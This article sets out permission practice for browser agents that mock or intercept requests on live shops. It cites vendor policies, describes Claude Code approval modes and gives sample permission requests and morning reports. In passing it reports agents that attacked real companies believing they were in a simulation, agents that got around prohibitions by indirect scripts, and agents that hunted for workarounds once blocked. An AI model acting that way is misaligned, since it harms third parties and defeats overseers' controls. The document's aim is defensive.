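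In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them apply to people outside the conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and acting with care includes considering the circumstances of the people it affects.

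Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that OpenAI had moved the section on controlling side effects from "root" level, which users can't override, to "user" level, which they can. He regretted the change, though he relayed an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. It would matter most when the user doesn't own the system. Users can reasonably tell an agent not to worry about their own files, but they have no right to say the same about a shop's other customers, so the rules on harm and care have to protect those customers.

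Another rule that remains at root level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. This addresses the mistake Anthropic's models made when they attacked real companies, thinking they were in a simulation. Mowshowitz also noted a new rule against getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If a user refuses a route, an agent that followed this rule wouldn't use a script to fake the same response.

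These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task, so a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the code would report that a practice form was down instead of trying the real one.

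#### When browser agents ask

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have each published a list of what their browser agents need approval to do. Google's is in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Microsoft's is in *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025), which covers a preview of its agent in Edge, and Anthropic's is in the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

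| Agent | What it asks about | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini in Chrome | Opening sensitive sites such as banks, signing in with a saved password, purchases, messages and other consequential actions | It is meant to work only on sites relevant to the task |
| Actions in Edge (preview) | Sites outside an approved list, sites that seem unrelated to the task, and sensitive contexts such as email or health | It can't use anything outside the page, such as the browser's settings |
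| Claude in Chrome | Entering sensitive information, granting authorizations and changing permission settings | Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts and deleting things permanently |

None of the three mentions intercepting requests. These agents mostly read, click and type, so their makers had less reason to include it. But the lists are organized by site and by type of action, and the overwritten shop settings might not fit any category, because saving a settings page isn't a purchase, a message or a deletion. It might count as a "consequential action" in Chrome, but Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause" before one.

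Parker's design also separates sites that an agent may only read from sites where it may click and type. That would suit a test with mocks, because the agent could read the live shop but press buttons only on the test copy. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

### Six cases

The published rules leave the agent to decide which browser mocks are acceptable. The table sorts the common cases by what could happen to other people's data. It applies when the user is responsible for the shop and hasn't already asked for the specific interception.

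| Case | What the agent should do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mocking on a development server with no live connections | Go ahead | No outside user or real record depends on it |
| Mocking a read on a production page, in a session that sends no writes | Go ahead and disclose | Other visitors see the real page, but the user could mistake the fake data for real data |
| Testing a development script on a live page | Ask the user | The script can send real requests that nobody planned |
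| Altering headers sent to a live server | Ask the user | The server receives the change and may act on it |
| Mocking before a write to a live service | Remove the mock, reload the page, then ask the user about the write | The page could otherwise save invented values over real ones |
| Failing requests at a production gateway | Require the owner's authorization | Customers lose part of the service without having agreed to it |

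An agent needs permission from whoever is responsible for a live service, who may not be the user, for any script, header or write that could affect it. A customer can tell an agent to block a shop's advertisements or fake a price in the customer's own browser to see how the page looks, but can't authorize it to try a homemade checkout script on the shop's server. Without the shop's authorization, the agent would have to limit itself to reading.

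An agent also doesn't need to ask for something the user has just told it to do. If a developer writes, "Load the new `checkout.js` on the live page and measure how long it takes," the agent has permission to load and time the script, but not to place an order. If the developer writes only "make checkout faster", testing on the live page is the agent's own idea, and it should ask first.

Testing a development script carries very little risk if the script only changes the layout, the session is signed out and the agent has confirmed that the page sends no writes. Such a test is much like a read-only mock, so the agent could reasonably run it without asking and disclose it. The agent always needs to ask before testing a script that handles payments, because a bug is most likely to show up in the request that could do harm.

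The permission needed to change a request header varies even more. Changing the language header to get a live page in French is ordinary browsing, and the agent only has to mention it. Adding a login token or a debug header changes what the server may do, so the user should decide. Some servers rely on a header that gives the visitor's network address to limit how many requests each visitor can make. Only the server's owner can authorize faking that address to get past the limit.

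If an agent has faked a response on a live system and then wants to save a change, it should reload the real settings before asking the user for permission. It can then show those settings and the one change it wants to make. If it asks first and reloads afterward, the user will have approved values that are no longer on the page. On an isolated test copy, an agent can save invented values without asking, because the copy often exists for that purpose.

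A gateway rule needs the owner's authorization even if it is meant to match only a test account, because a mistake in the matching condition could apply it to every customer. The owner can authorize a series of experiments in advance. On staging, no customer would notice a failure, but the rule could spoil the results of colleagues testing through the same gateway, so the agent should first check with whoever runs the staging system.

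### Are browser mocks high-risk?

Some people would require more caution with browser mocks than the table does. PolicyLayer's *browser_mock_set* rates a tool that makes a page's script requests return fake data as "High Risk". PolicyLayer reasons that such a tool can change how an application behaves, deceive the user and affect security controls. This is true of some mocks. For example, a fake permissions response could make a page display admin buttons, and a fake success response (HTTP 201) could convince a shop's owner that checkout works.

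But PolicyLayer's recommended policy doesn't fit its rating. The policy lets an agent call the tool up to ten times a minute without confirmation, and one call is enough to answer every order with a fake success message for the rest of a session. The limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not the deception PolicyLayer describes. PolicyLayer also sells the software that enforces these policies, which gives it a reason to rate tools as risky.

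The opposing view is that asking about harmless mocks makes the important questions less effective. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically. Suppose an agent is checking how a product page displays twelve stock levels, and it asks permission for each mock. When it then asks in the same format about a script on the live checkout, the user may approve it out of habit. The evidence that people catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session makes this a serious problem.

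Willison, writing mainly about malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, wanted to rely less on anyone's judgment. He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections to an AI check that might let something through. For browser mocks, the equivalent is a test session that can't send writes to the live shop. The agent could then set as many mocks as it liked without asking permission. The limit would also have to apply outside the browser, because a development server could otherwise forward a write to the shop.

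Both sides are partly right, because they have different mocks in mind. A single rating for the whole tool would cover both a fake stock level and a fake order confirmation, since the same command produces them. It makes more sense to decide whether to ask based on the host and whether a write could follow. Disclosing every mock that affects the result addresses the risk of deception, and for a read-only mock the user needs that disclosure more than a permission prompt.

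### A poor request and a good one

Suppose an agent wants to test a new checkout script on the live shop. A poor request might look like this:

```
I need to intercept some network requests to continue. Allow? [y/N]
```

The user can't tell from this whether the agent wants to hide an advertisement or cut off payments. "To continue" also suggests that refusing will end the task. A good request gives the user enough to make a decision:

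```
May I test the new checkout script on the live shop?

Host:      shop.example (live)
Pattern:   https://shop.example/assets/checkout.js
Effect:    my browser loads the new script instead of the live one.
           I'll block POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests to
           shop.example and won't place an order.
People:    other visitors keep the current script. If my block
           misses a request, the shop could record a false order.
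Duration:  about 5 minutes, ending by 15:00 at the latest
Removal:   I'll remove both rules, reload the page and check that
           the live script is back.
If not:    I'll test it on test.shop.example instead.
```

The pattern matches only one file on one host, so the replacement can't affect another page by accident. The "People" line includes what happens if the precaution fails, because users have nothing to weigh if they are told there is no risk. The last line makes it easy to refuse and explains that refusing would mean losing a realistic test on the live page, not the whole task.

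The request still takes under a minute to read, but an agent should use the full form only for cases that need a decision.

A plain "yes" may be too vague if Claude Code's automatic check doesn't have access to Claude's question. "Yes, replace `checkout.js` on `shop.example` until 15:00" names the action, the host and the time limit, and is also more useful to a colleague who later wants to know who approved the test.

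If the user can't speak for the shop, the agent should send the same permission request to someone who can, or give it to the user to forward. The agent should name the approver in its report. If the user says a manager approved a gateway rule that makes customers' requests fail, the agent should confirm this with the manager or in a record it can check, even though the user may be right.

### When nobody can answer

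Many agents work overnight or in automated systems where nobody sees a permission prompt. An unanswered prompt should count as a refusal, as it does in agent-browser.

Claude Code follows the same principle. In recent versions, a non-interactive run with no permission mode set denies any call that needs approval, unless the operator has arranged approval in advance. The stricter `dontAsk` setting denies any call that would normally cause a prompt, including calls to the tool Claude uses to ask questions. Makers of outside tools can also mark a tool as requiring a person's response. Claude Code then prompts the user even if a rule would otherwise allow the tool, and under `dontAsk` it denies the call. A browser tool that submits orders would be a good tool to mark this way.

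In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end a non-interactive run if its actions were repeatedly blocked. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working. This is more useful, because a forbidden request doesn't stop the rest of an overnight task. But it also gives the agent more time to look for a way around the obstacle, which is how several of the reported incidents began. The instructions for an unattended task should therefore specify an acceptable substitute, such as the test copy, and tell the agent to skip the step if the substitute fails too.

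The user can settle most of this before leaving. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects, which is easier if the limits are explicit. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec suggested recording the agreed scope, including the permitted tools, a maximum cost and an end time. The end time was mandatory, and the agent had to stop when it was reached. An approval for a mock on the live shop could likewise expire at 02:00.

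Important limits shouldn't exist only in the conversation. Claude Code's check applies an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", and Claude can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the check reads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code drops that message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee. An overnight task is likely to be long, so the owner should protect the live shop with a deny rule.

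By morning, the agent should have finished whatever didn't need permission and left a note like this:

```
Done:      checked the "Out of stock" message on the live page,
           using a fake stock level in my own browser
Not done:  the new checkout script on the live shop, because
           nobody was available to approve it
Instead:   tested the script on test.shop.example, where it worked
Active:    no routes or mocks left
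Question:  may I test the script on the live page today?
```

An agent doesn't need permission to remove a rule it set itself. If it discovers that its own route is blocking requests that should go through, it should remove the route, reload the page and report what happened. If someone else set the rule, the agent should leave it in place and alert the owner. A gateway rule that rejects 1% of requests, for example, may look like a fault but could be an approved experiment or a defense against an attack.
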